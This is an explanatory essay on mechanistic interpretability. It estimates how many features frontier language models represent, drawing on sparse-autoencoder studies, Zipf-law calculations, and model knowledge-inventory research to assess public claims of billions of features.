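# How many features frontier language models hold, and what a complete dictionary of them would cost

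## What is a feature, and who says there are billions of them?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internals of neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. In language models, researchers look for *features*, which are properties of the text, such as being a question or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, that a model represents in its internal activity. By 2024 they had lists of tens of millions of candidate features for a single model. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the GPT and Claude models, have suggested that a complete list would have billions of entries or more.

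### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which number in the dozens in a large model. Each layer does arithmetic on the lists for the current token and the tokens before it, then adds the result to the current token's list, which researchers call the residual stream. A token's *activations* at a given layer are the *d* numbers in its list at that point. The dimension *d* is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, a much-studied model from 2019, and several thousand or more in large models. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, often keep *d* secret.

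Layers contain neurons, units that each compute a single number. Many neurons seemed to stand for more than one thing, although researchers had hoped each would stand for only one. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Much of the field therefore turned from single neurons to directions. The d activations specify a point in a space of d dimensions, as two numbers specify a point on a map, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of all d numbers.

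Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put the idea into mathematics. Each feature has a strength z, a number that depends only on the text, and a representation vector a, a list of d numbers that gives its direction. With *m* features in all, the activations are the weighted sum

activations = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The billions refer, or should refer, to the true number m. To read a feature back out, a later part of the model or a researcher multiplies the activations entry by entry with a probe vector b and adds up the results (the dot product). The reading works if the sum is close to z. Interpretability researchers call the assumption that models store features in this way the linear representation hypothesis.

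### More features than dimensions

If every feature's direction had to be exactly perpendicular to all the others, a layer with d dimensions could hold at most d features. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, models exceed this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

For example, three features can share two dimensions. When d = 2, the activations are a point on a plane, and features A, B and C can be represented by three arrows of length 1 from the origin, 120 degrees apart. The same arrows serve as probes, and the dot product of any two of them is −0.5. When only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Those two false readings are *interference*, the signal that one feature adds to the reading of another because their directions overlap. It does no harm here, because a unit that turns negative numbers into zero recovers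 the right answer.

When A and B are both present, their arrows add up to a new arrow that points halfway between them. A and B then read 0.5 each and C reads −1, which is enough to identify the two that are present, though at half their true strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activations are zero, just as they are for a text with none of the three properties.

So a sheet of paper, which has two dimensions, can hold three features if they rarely all occur together. A space with several thousand dimensions can hold far more features per dimension, because two random directions in it are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. Features also seem to occur together rarely in language. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) points out that only a small fraction of all concepts matters in any given context.

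### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher who records activations sees only the sum, and has to work out both the directions and their strengths from many examples. The usual tool is a *dictionary*, or *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the one that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized model.

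The first half of the network, the encoder, takes the activations x and computes a number f for each of the *n* entries in the list. It takes the dot product of x with a vector that belongs to the entry, adds an offset, and replaces any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, holds a direction v for each entry and builds an approximation of the activations:

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

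where b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all the vectors and offsets so that the following quantity, averaged over a great many tokens, becomes as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖v₁‖ + f₂‖v₂‖ + … + fₙ‖vₙ‖)

The left term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The right term is the sparsity penalty. Every non-zero f adds to it, so training favors using few entries for each token, and the constant λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Including the lengths ‖v‖ prevents training from shrinking the penalty just by making each f tiny and each v long. Some other designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries on each token.

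Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*. The *active count*, *k*, is the number of latents (or of true features) that are non-zero on one token; papers also call it L0. A latent is *alive* if it fires at least once in a large test sample and *dead* if it never does.

Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Roughly 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was 35% in the middle dictionary and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million latents that activated at least once.

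That test works poorly for rare features. If a layer holds a billion features and 300 of them are active on each token, the average feature is active once in about 3 million tokens. Most are active far less often, because a minority of common features accounts for much of the activity. A latent that fires once in a hundred million tokens will probably look dead in a sample of ten million, even if it matches its feature perfectly.

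### A latent is not automatically a feature

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but it doesn't require a latent to match a property that the model represents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, notes that if the dictionary keeps growing, this objective eventually assigns one latent to each data point, which reconstructs the data well but explains very little.

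Real dictionaries show milder mismatches. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent for popular tourist attractions, which fires on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The largest has a latent whose strongest activations are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, though it also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. It is not obvious whether the model has one of these features, both, or something else that the two latents approximate. In GPT-4, OpenAI found many latents that fired with no clear pattern.

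The latents a dictionary contains also depend on the text it was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat transcripts had one.

Papers from the companies usually call latents "features", so their numbers are easy to misread. In "34 million features", the number is n, a size that the researchers chose before training, not an estimate of m. Sharkey and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a satisfying formal definition of a feature, so m itself depends on a provisional one.

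### The public statements

The Claude 3 Sonnet paper of May 2024 does not estimate the number of features. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they did not know how many there were or how they would recognise a complete set, and they wondered whether that was "even the right frame". They believed their list was far from complete even for the single layer they had studied. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short", and that collecting the features of every layer would take much more computation than training the model took.

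Two weeks later, on June 6, 2024, OpenAI announced a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 and wrote, in a list of limitations, that a full map of the concepts in frontier models "may need to scale to billions or trillions of features". This figure refers to n, the size of the dictionary that researchers might have to build, and to frontier models in general. A trillion is a thousand times a billion, so the range is wide, and the announcement includes no calculation to support it. Just before giving the figure, OpenAI acknowledged that when GPT-4's activations passed through the dictionary, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute.

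Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave some reasoning for a figure in the billions in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes. Olah started from 13 million features, presumably the alive latents of the largest Sonnet dictionary, and argued from Claude's knowledge of San Francisco's streets and coffee shops that there were at least two orders of magnitude more, which gives a minimum of 1.3 billion. Olah also suggested that most features might be too rare for dictionaries ever to find, and compared them to dark matter. Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and the estimate deserves about that much weight because it rests on a single city.

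The boldest claim about small models comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model" and that bigger models are more complicated still. He did not say what counts as small. If he meant a model with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), there would be only a few parameters for each concept. He also credited Anthropic with finding over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a count that seems to include the dead latents. That is 3% of his billion, but the live ones alone are a little over 1%.

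These statements refer to different quantities. OpenAI's is about latents, Amodei's is about concepts in a whole model, and Olah's extrapolates from one layer. None of them is a measurement. The only things anyone had counted were the latents in dictionaries that their makers considered incomplete.

By late 2026 some researchers were questioning the assumptions behind these figures. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise presents neurons as sparse and open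 to concise description. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

If neurons are the right parts to list, the list is much shorter. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of them. The neuron count still wouldn't determine m, because several neurons together can represent something that none of them represents alone. Interpretable neurons also don't rule out superposition in the residual stream, where Anthropic trained its Sonnet dictionaries. In Qwen3-32B, all the neurons write into a stream with d = 5,120, which has room for only 5,120 perpendicular directions.

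*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its main effort, from breaking models down completely into components to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The size of a complete dictionary is still worth knowing because it bears on whether complete decomposition was ever practical.

Researchers could estimate the number of features in three ways. The first is to count the things that a frontier model evidently knows and assume a feature for each, as Olah did for San Francisco. The second is to track how many known concepts get their own latent as dictionaries grow, and extend the curve. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives some support to this approach with a theory in which larger dictionaries recover more and more of the most common features. The third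 is to calculate how many directions fit into one layer before interference drowns out the signal. Garg and colleagues prove that this number can grow exponentially with d, but a model may use only a small part of that capacity.

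## How many things does a frontier model know about?

Extending Olah's San Francisco count to the whole world requires estimating how many people, places, species and other things appear in the training text often enough for a model to learn them.

### A count from Zipf's law

Texts mention a few things constantly and most things rarely. Zipf's law roughly describes this pattern. Under this law, the rth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r^s, where s is the *Zipf exponent*. With s = 1, the tenth item comes up a tenth as often as the first, and the millionth item a millionth as often. With a larger s, frequency falls more steeply with rank.

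Suppose a corpus contains T mentions in all, divided among N possible items. The mentions of all the items have to add up to T, so the item of rank r has

T / (H · rˢ) mentions, where H = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … + 1/Nˢ

This is at least c for every rank up to

R = (T / (c · H))^(1/s)

R is therefore the number of items with at least c mentions. (If the formula gives more than N, the answer is N.)

For a frontier model, let T be ten trillion, N a billion and c 1,000. With s = 1, H is about 21.3, so the most common item has about 470 billion mentions and the item of rank r has about 470 billion divided by r. That number stays above 1,000 until r reaches about 470 million, which is R. With s = 1.5 and the same corpus and cutoff, H is only about 2.6 and R is about 2.4 million, almost 200 times smaller.

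The table shows how many of the billion items reach the cutoff for other choices of s and c.

| Exponent s | c = 100 | c = 1,000 | c = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | all 1 billion | all 1 billion | 89 million |
| 1 | all 1 billion | 470 million | 47 million |
| 1.2 | 350 million | 52 million | 7.6 million |
| 1.5 | 11 million | 2.4 million | 0.5 million |

The same simple model can therefore give a count of half a million items or a billion. The size of the corpus doesn't narrow this down, because T and c enter the formula only as a ratio. Ten trillion mentions is a high estimate, because large training sets have at least that many tokens but most tokens don't name anything. If the true figure is one trillion, the right-hand column gives the results for c = 1,000. The number of possible items matters much less. Raising it from one billion to ten billion lowers the count for s = 1 and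 c = 1,000 only from 470 million to about 420 million.

We can check Olah's minimum of 1.3 billion features with the same formula. With s = 1, a model would know that many items only if it could learn an item from about 360 mentions. With s = 1.5, the 1.3-billionth item would probably not appear in the corpus.

An exponent of 1.5 can't hold for the whole curve, because the most common item would then get 38% of all mentions. But real curves bend, so a curve that is fairly flat among famous things could still be that steep among obscure ones, which make up most of the items.

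### Registries and inventories

Existing registries give an idea of how many things there are to mention. Wikidata, the free database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, had 101,103,735 items at the end of 2022, 5% more than a year earlier, according to Wikimedia. The Catalogue of Life, which aims to list every known species, had over 2.2 million living species, according to *Catalogue of Life 2025* (Plata and Bánki, 2025). Taxonomists recognise about 2.3 million, according to the description of the September 2026 edition on Global Names' *Catalogue of Life* page. The largest registry, which belongs to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, lists over 290 million chemical substances.

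Together these registries list about 400 million items, with some overlap because Wikidata also has entries for species and chemicals. A billion known entities would therefore have to include many things the registries leave out, such as the streets and coffee shops in Olah's argument.

The registries also list many things that texts rarely mention. CAS's open collection of common and frequently regulated chemicals has nearly 500,000 substances, about one in 600 of those in its full registry. Most of the others probably appear in only a handful of papers or patents.

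A more direct approach is to ask the model to list what it knows. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*. They first asked the model for everything it knew about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, as triples, which are short statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object. They then asked the same about every new name in the answers, and so on. After 18 days and $14,136 in usage fees, they had 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. Both totals are inflated, because the method counted an entity again for each spelling of its name, and only 75.5% of 1,000 triples checked against the web were true.

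*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) fixed the double counting in a new run, mostly with GPT-5.1. The method gives each entity a short description, so it can separate the city of Munich from the film *Munich* and merge "Île-de-France" with "Île-de-France region". The run reduced 2.3 million names to 1.59 million entities, with 38.4 million triples. Human checkers could confirm 96% of the sampled entities.

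Of 1,000 random entities from the set GPT-5.1 knows about, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, although Wikidata is more than sixty times larger than that set. So GPT-5.1 knows about things that Wikidata's volunteers have not catalogued, and a registry's size is not an upper limit on how many things a model knows about.

The figure of 1.59 million is a minimum. Hu and colleagues think many rare entities are probably missing. Their method finds only things that the model names while describing something else, and few descriptions of San Francisco mention any particular coffee shop.

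Their data also provide some evidence about the exponent. In the finished inventory, 55.6% of the entities occur only once and 16.4% occur five times or more. If Zipf's law holds, the share of items with at least c occurrences is c^(-1/s), so these percentages imply an exponent s between 0.85 and 0.9. An exponent of 1.5 would put 34% of entities at five or more. This favors the top rows of the table, but only weakly, because the occurrences come from GPT-5.1's answers rather than its training text, and because a search that stops early will have found many entities only once, which makes the exponent look smaller than it is.

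### How rare a fact can be

The cutoff c is the number of times something has to appear in training before a model learns it. Early research on this used much weaker models. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size, and Mallen and colleagues found that models were unreliable about less popular subjects. Researchers usually concluded that the models lacked the capacity to store rare facts.

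Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 questions. The questions cover facts such as when a certain bridge opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li sorted them into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to tier six if Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it correctly and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, did not. Tier seven contains the questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed to answer correctly.

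GPT-5.5 answered 67.4% of the tier-six questions. The best models reached about 22–28% on tier seven, which includes researchers whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, though Li attributes part of that score to lucky guesses. Among open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score, and at a given size newer models knew no more than older ones. Larger models evidently know about more of the obscure subjects, but none of the models tested knew about all of them.

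Li's results also show that knowing about something is a matter of degree. For places and institutions with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding or opening year 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge's name appears constantly in texts about it, but its opening year seldom does. Li concludes that each fact must be mentioned often enough for a model to learn it, however famous its subject is.

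There may be no sharp cutoff even for a single fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, across languages, the model's chance of recalling a fact rose steadily with how often the fact appeared in the training text. The Zipf calculation simplifies this gradual rise to a sharp cutoff.

Recall is also a poor measure of what a model stores. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing piece. They had excluded facts that a model could guess. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed this test for 95–98% of the facts. The models failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the same facts when the researchers asked plain questions without providing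 the article or letting the models reason first.

Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Of those stored facts, it could recall 84.6% of the ones from the popular pages and 63.3% of the ones from the unpopular pages. Calderon and colleagues infer that many of the failures in the earlier studies were failures of recall, which would mean that models store more rare facts than researchers had thought.

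It is unclear how far this extends beyond Wikipedia. Most of Wikipedia is fairly obscure. *LMEnt* (2025) divides its entities into head, torso and tail by how often other articles link to them, and places 99.7% outside the head. But developers probably give Wikipedia more weight in training than sources such as a café's few dozen online reviews.

An inventory contains only the facts a model outputs, so it misses those the model stores but fails to recall. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) gave 20 models the kind of prompt used for the GPTKB inventories, covering 500 random Wikipedia subjects, and compared the answers with facts from Wikipedia and the web. No model produced more than 35% of the reference facts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17.2% at a lower reasoning setting and 30.6% at a higher one, although raising the setting adds no knowledge. GPT-5.4 returned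 an empty list for 32 of 100 people, perhaps because its training discourages it from talking about individuals.

Models also describe things that don't exist. Giordano and Razniewski invented 100 entities, including a "Milan Flying Public Transport System". GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them and Meta's Llama 4 Scout for 91. Models make up facts about real but obscure subjects too. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of longer texts that GPT-5 wrote about places and other entities at 0.74–0.88 for popular ones and 0.50–0.63 for rare ones. A fluent answer about a coffee shop is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the shop, so Olah's argument has to rest on answers that someone has checked.

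A GPT-5-generation model probably holds information about many times more entities than the 1.59 million in its inventory, and developers have since released stronger models. Tens of millions of entities seems likely, and hundreds of millions is possible. No test so far has shown a model holding information about a billion.

### Does each known thing have its own feature?

Even an exact count of the things a model knows about would equal m, the true number of features, only if each thing had exactly one feature and the model had no other features. Templeton and colleagues looked at the first condition in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then explained what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the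 concept.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas. Yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found. They may be right, but their test can miss a latent that ranks sixth, and the model may not have a separate feature for every borough.

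They raise that last possibility themselves. A model can specify a thing by combining broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together suggest New York City. Buffalo also fits both, but one or two more features would separate the two cities. Thirty independent yes-or-no features have about 1.07 billion combinations, enough in principle to give every item in the Zipf calculation its own code.

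Another experiment in the same paper shows features working together in this way. Templeton and colleagues had Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer, Sacramento, depended most on five latents, which stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The model didn't need a feature for this particular fact because it could work it out from features for the things involved. The researchers admit they picked a clean example, but it suggests that the 38.4 million triples in GPT-5.1's inventory don't require 38.4 million features.

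Combination works less well for arbitrary details. Two coffee shops on the same street share nearly all their broad properties, but neither "coffee shop" nor the street name implies when either one opened. A model that can answer questions about both must have stored these details separately in its weights. It may not need a separate direction in its activations for each shop, because the shops have different names, and a later layer could respond to the combination of words in a name and add the right details to the residual stream. Whether that combination should count as a feature depends on the definition of a feature.

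How often something appears in the training text may determine whether it gets its own direction. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how well a simple linear rule captures relations inside a model, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. In OLMo, a family of open models, the fit correlated more strongly with how often the two names appeared together in the training text (0.82) than with how often the first name appeared at all (0.66). Above a certain number of joint appearances, the relation was almost perfectly linear. That number was far lower for two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters than for one with a billion, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

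The study is about relations, so it doesn't directly show which entities have features. But if the same holds for entities, a model could know about a rare one without representing it in the linear form that dictionaries are built to find. The model would then have fewer linear features for entities than entities it knows about, and most of the missing features would be in the tail of rare entities, where Olah expects most of the features to be.

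### Features that no list of things counts

A language model also has to handle grammar, code, tone and reasoning, none of which appear in a registry. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has separate latents for the word "alone", the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", and a person's need to be alone. Templeton and colleagues also found latents for elements of computer code and latents that fire at a particular position in a list, whatever the list contains. The code latents they identified using Python examples also worked to some extent on Java, a related language, but not on Haskell, a more distant one. If the model keeps separate features for distant languages, each code pattern may need several features.

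No one knows how many features of this kind there are. An English dictionary has hundreds of thousands of words, and a grammar book has perhaps thousands of rules, so features for individual words and rules would add little to a total in the hundreds of millions. Features for a word in a particular setting, like the one for "be", could add far more, because the number of pairs of words and settings grows much faster than the number of words.

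Memorised text could add still more features. Olah mentions in the notes from Anthropic that models may have "memorization features", which would be very numerous and each fire extremely rarely. To recite a speech word for word, a model has to keep track of where it is in the speech. If every position in every memorised text had its own feature, a thousand-word speech would need a thousand features, and a million such texts would need a billion. The model could instead combine one feature for each text with position features that all texts share, as the list latents do for lists. The same million texts would then need little more than a million features.

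## What do ever larger dictionaries say about the features still missing?

Dictionaries offer more direct evidence than registries and inventories of what a frontier model might have features for. Researchers can check which concepts have their own latent in a small dictionary, which gain one in a larger dictionary, and which still have none.

### Which concepts have a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Besides the London boroughs, Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. All had one-word names with few other meanings, and some appear in text far more often than others. The standard for a match was fairly strict. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists, with Richard Feynman as an example, would not count as a Feynman latent, but one for such physicists and especially Feynman just barely would.

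They then compared the results with how often each name appears in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements that appear often almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the dividing line fell at about the same frequency in all four categories.

A concept has an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency is slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents. The three dictionaries have about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million alive latents, so in the largest, a concept reaches an even chance at slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

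If the rule keeps holding, a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents to have one for about half of the concepts that appear once in a billion tokens.

This is a long extrapolation. The numbers of alive latents in the three dictionaries span a factor of 11, and a billion is 85 times the largest. The concepts all have distinctive names, so the rule may not apply to features for grammar, code or tone. The frequencies are also rough. Templeton and colleagues searched for each name with a space on either side, which counts the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal and misses any name followed by a comma.

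It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency in Sonnet's training text or in the dictionaries' training text matters. The two texts were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If a dictionary has no feature for a rare concept, Sonnet may not have one either, or Sonnet may have one that the dictionary had too few examples to learn.

The dictionary that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 is evidence against reading the growing share of dead latents (2%, 35% and 65%) as a sign that the larger Sonnet dictionaries were running out of features to find. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that only 7% of the GPT-4 dictionary's 16 million latents were dead by the same ten-million-token test. That left about 15 million alive, more than in the largest Sonnet dictionary, which had twice as many latents in total.

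Gao and colleagues achieved this by starting each latent's encoder and decoder with matching directions, and by adding a term to the training objective that pushes dead latents to account for the remaining error. Without such measures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died. Most of the dead latents in the Sonnet dictionaries therefore probably resulted from a training problem, as Templeton and colleagues suspected.

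### The San Francisco argument

Olah's minimum of 1.3 billion features starts from the same Sonnet dictionary, which has latents for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods. In the notes from Anthropic, Olah supposes that each neighborhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks that Claude knows about. If the model has a feature for each, it has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, and the additional ones are correspondingly rarer. Olah also points out that the dictionary had no latent for Chris Olah, whom Claude knew about.

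The frequency rule gives nearly the same number. If a typical coffee shop appears in text a hundred times less often than the rarest concepts with latents, it appears about once in 1.2 billion tokens. A dictionary would then need about 1.2 billion alive latents to have an even chance of including it. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both calculations start from the same dictionary and assume that the model has a separate feature for each shop.

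The rule can also give much larger numbers. Something with 1,000 mentions in a corpus of ten trillion tokens appears once in ten billion tokens, so the dictionary would need ten billion alive latents. The Zipf calculation with s = 1 put only 470 million named things above that cutoff. The two figures are compatible if named things make up a small part of the dictionary and features for grammar, code and everything else make up the rest.

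The rule gives the dictionary size needed to find a feature of a given rarity, if the feature exists. It doesn't show how rare the concepts behind the model's features can get. Olah suggests that most features may be too rare ever to find, unless someone invents a method that is orders of magnitude more efficient.

### Why common features come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain the order with a simple model. Suppose that feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, always at strength 1, and that all features have perpendicular directions. If the dictionary has no latent for the feature, the reconstruction error is 1 each time the feature appears. If it does have one, it rebuilds the feature perfectly and incurs only the sparsity penalty λ. The average loss per token is therefore

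loss = λ × (sum of pᵢ over features with a latent) + (sum of pᵢ over features without one)

A latent for feature i lowers the loss by pᵢ(1 − λ). With λ = 0.1, a latent lowers the loss by 0.009 if its feature is present on one token in 100, and by 0.00009 if its feature is present on one token in 10,000. The loss is therefore lowest when a dictionary with n latents has one for each of the n most common features. In this model, the billionth most common feature gets a latent only once the dictionary has a billion latents.

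The model leaves out that directions overlap and that latents sometimes combine several features. It also ignores that some features are much stronger than others when they appear, so a strong rare feature may be worth more than a weak common one. These omissions may be why Templeton and colleagues found that a feature's chance of having a latent changes gradually, without a sharp cutoff. Michaud and colleagues show that the order can also break down when features vary continuously, because one such feature can take up many latents.

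Experiments on artificial data support the general pattern. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixed 3,200 known features into activations with only 100 dimensions and trained four types of dictionary on them. When some features were more frequent than others, all four types captured only the most frequent ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial data for testing dictionaries, uses Zipf-like feature frequencies by default. It also notes that very rare features are hard to learn, while very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction error.

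Dictionary size also affects whether training gives the same result twice. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistent latents, reports an experiment on data with 50,000 clusters of varying frequency. With 80 or 160 latents, frequency had little to do with which latents reappeared when training was repeated. With 1,000 latents, the relationship was clearer, and more of the moderately frequent latents reappeared.

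Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a version of the same ordering without requiring perpendicular directions. In their theorem, a dictionary with n latents is sure to recover any feature whose frequency is more than a certain constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the nth. The theorem assumes the dictionary is close to the best possible for its size and that its active count is right.

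The guarantee is weak for the features at issue here. With a Zipf exponent of 1.5, the number of features it covers grows only as the cube root of n, which is about 230 for 12 million latents. If the exponent is 1 or less, the rare features have so much combined frequency that the theorem guarantees almost nothing until n is close to m. In simulations, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

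They also tested the idea on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a close match in all five larger dictionaries, and more common latents were more likely to have one. Larger dictionaries kept roughly the same number of broad latents and added a longer tail of specific ones. This is good evidence that dictionaries keep gaining new features as they grow, though the largest of these has only about a ninetieth of the number of latents alive in the largest Sonnet dictionary.

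### How quickly frequency falls

How much a dictionary misses depends on how quickly the frequency of features falls with rank. To estimate this, Michaud and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. They sorted the latents by how often they fire and measured the slope on a logarithmic scale, from the 100th most common latent to the 10,000th. The slope was −0.74 in a dictionary with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000.

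They appear to misinterpret these slopes. They write frequency as proportional to 1/i^(1+α), so the Zipf exponent s is 1 + α, and they conclude that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. By their own definition, a slope of −0.74 makes 1 + α equal to 0.74, so α is −0.26, and the other slope gives an α of −0.43. But their derivations require a positive α. It is simpler to read s directly from the slopes, as 0.74 and 0.57.

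Michaud and colleagues also suggest a second, "highly speculative" way to estimate α. A language model's own error falls as a power of its number of parameters. If models acquire features in order of frequency as they grow, the exponent of that power law should equal α. Published estimates of the exponent are 0.07 and 0.34, which would give s = 1.07 and s = 1.34.

The Sonnet study provides another estimate of s. If latents go to features in order of frequency, the frequency at the dividing line should fall as 1/nˢ, where n is the number of alive latents. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of alive latents rose about 11-fold and the frequency at the line fell by about the same factor, so s is close to 1. If s were 0.57, the frequency would have fallen only 4-fold.

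These differences in s have a huge effect. Call the sum of all the features' frequencies the layer's total activity. The most common n features account for a share

(1 + 1/2ˢ + … + 1/nˢ) / (1 + 1/2ˢ + … + 1/mˢ)

The table applies this to the 12 million alive latents of the largest Sonnet dictionary, assuming that each matches one of the 12 million most common features. This dictionary explains at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the last column shows how many features the layer would have if the dictionary captured exactly 65% of the activity and missing features accounted for the rest.

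| Source of the exponent | s | Share of activity if m is 1 billion | m if the share is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | 0.57 | 15% | 32 million |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 0.74 | 31% | 60 million |
| Sonnet dividing line | 1 | 79% | 100 billion |
| Language-model scaling, low estimate | 1.07 | 89% | no solution |
| Language-model scaling, high estimate | 1.34 | 99.7% | no solution |

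With the Gemma Scope exponents, the layer would have only tens of millions of features, and the Sonnet dictionary would contain a fifth or more of them. With s = 1, the layer would have a hundred billion features. With s = 1.07, the 12 million most common features account for at least 69% of the activity no matter how many others there are, so missing features could not explain all of the error.

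None of these estimates is very reliable. The Gemma Scope slopes come from a different model and from latents far more common than the ones in question. Latents also don't match features one to one, which distorts the slope. The Sonnet estimate is the most relevant because it comes from the right model and from much rarer concepts, but it rests on only three dictionaries.

The figures in the last column are also valid only if explained variance equals captured activity, and the two can differ widely. In one test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three types of dictionary explained 67–73% of the variance while recovering almost none of the true features. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found most of the features, or even that its latents match true features.

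### What is left in the error

When a layer's activations in GPT-4 were replaced with reconstructions from OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of its compute. The same dictionary preserved 98.2% of the performance on an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstructions with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero. Gao and colleagues argue that this measure is too lenient, because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores well.

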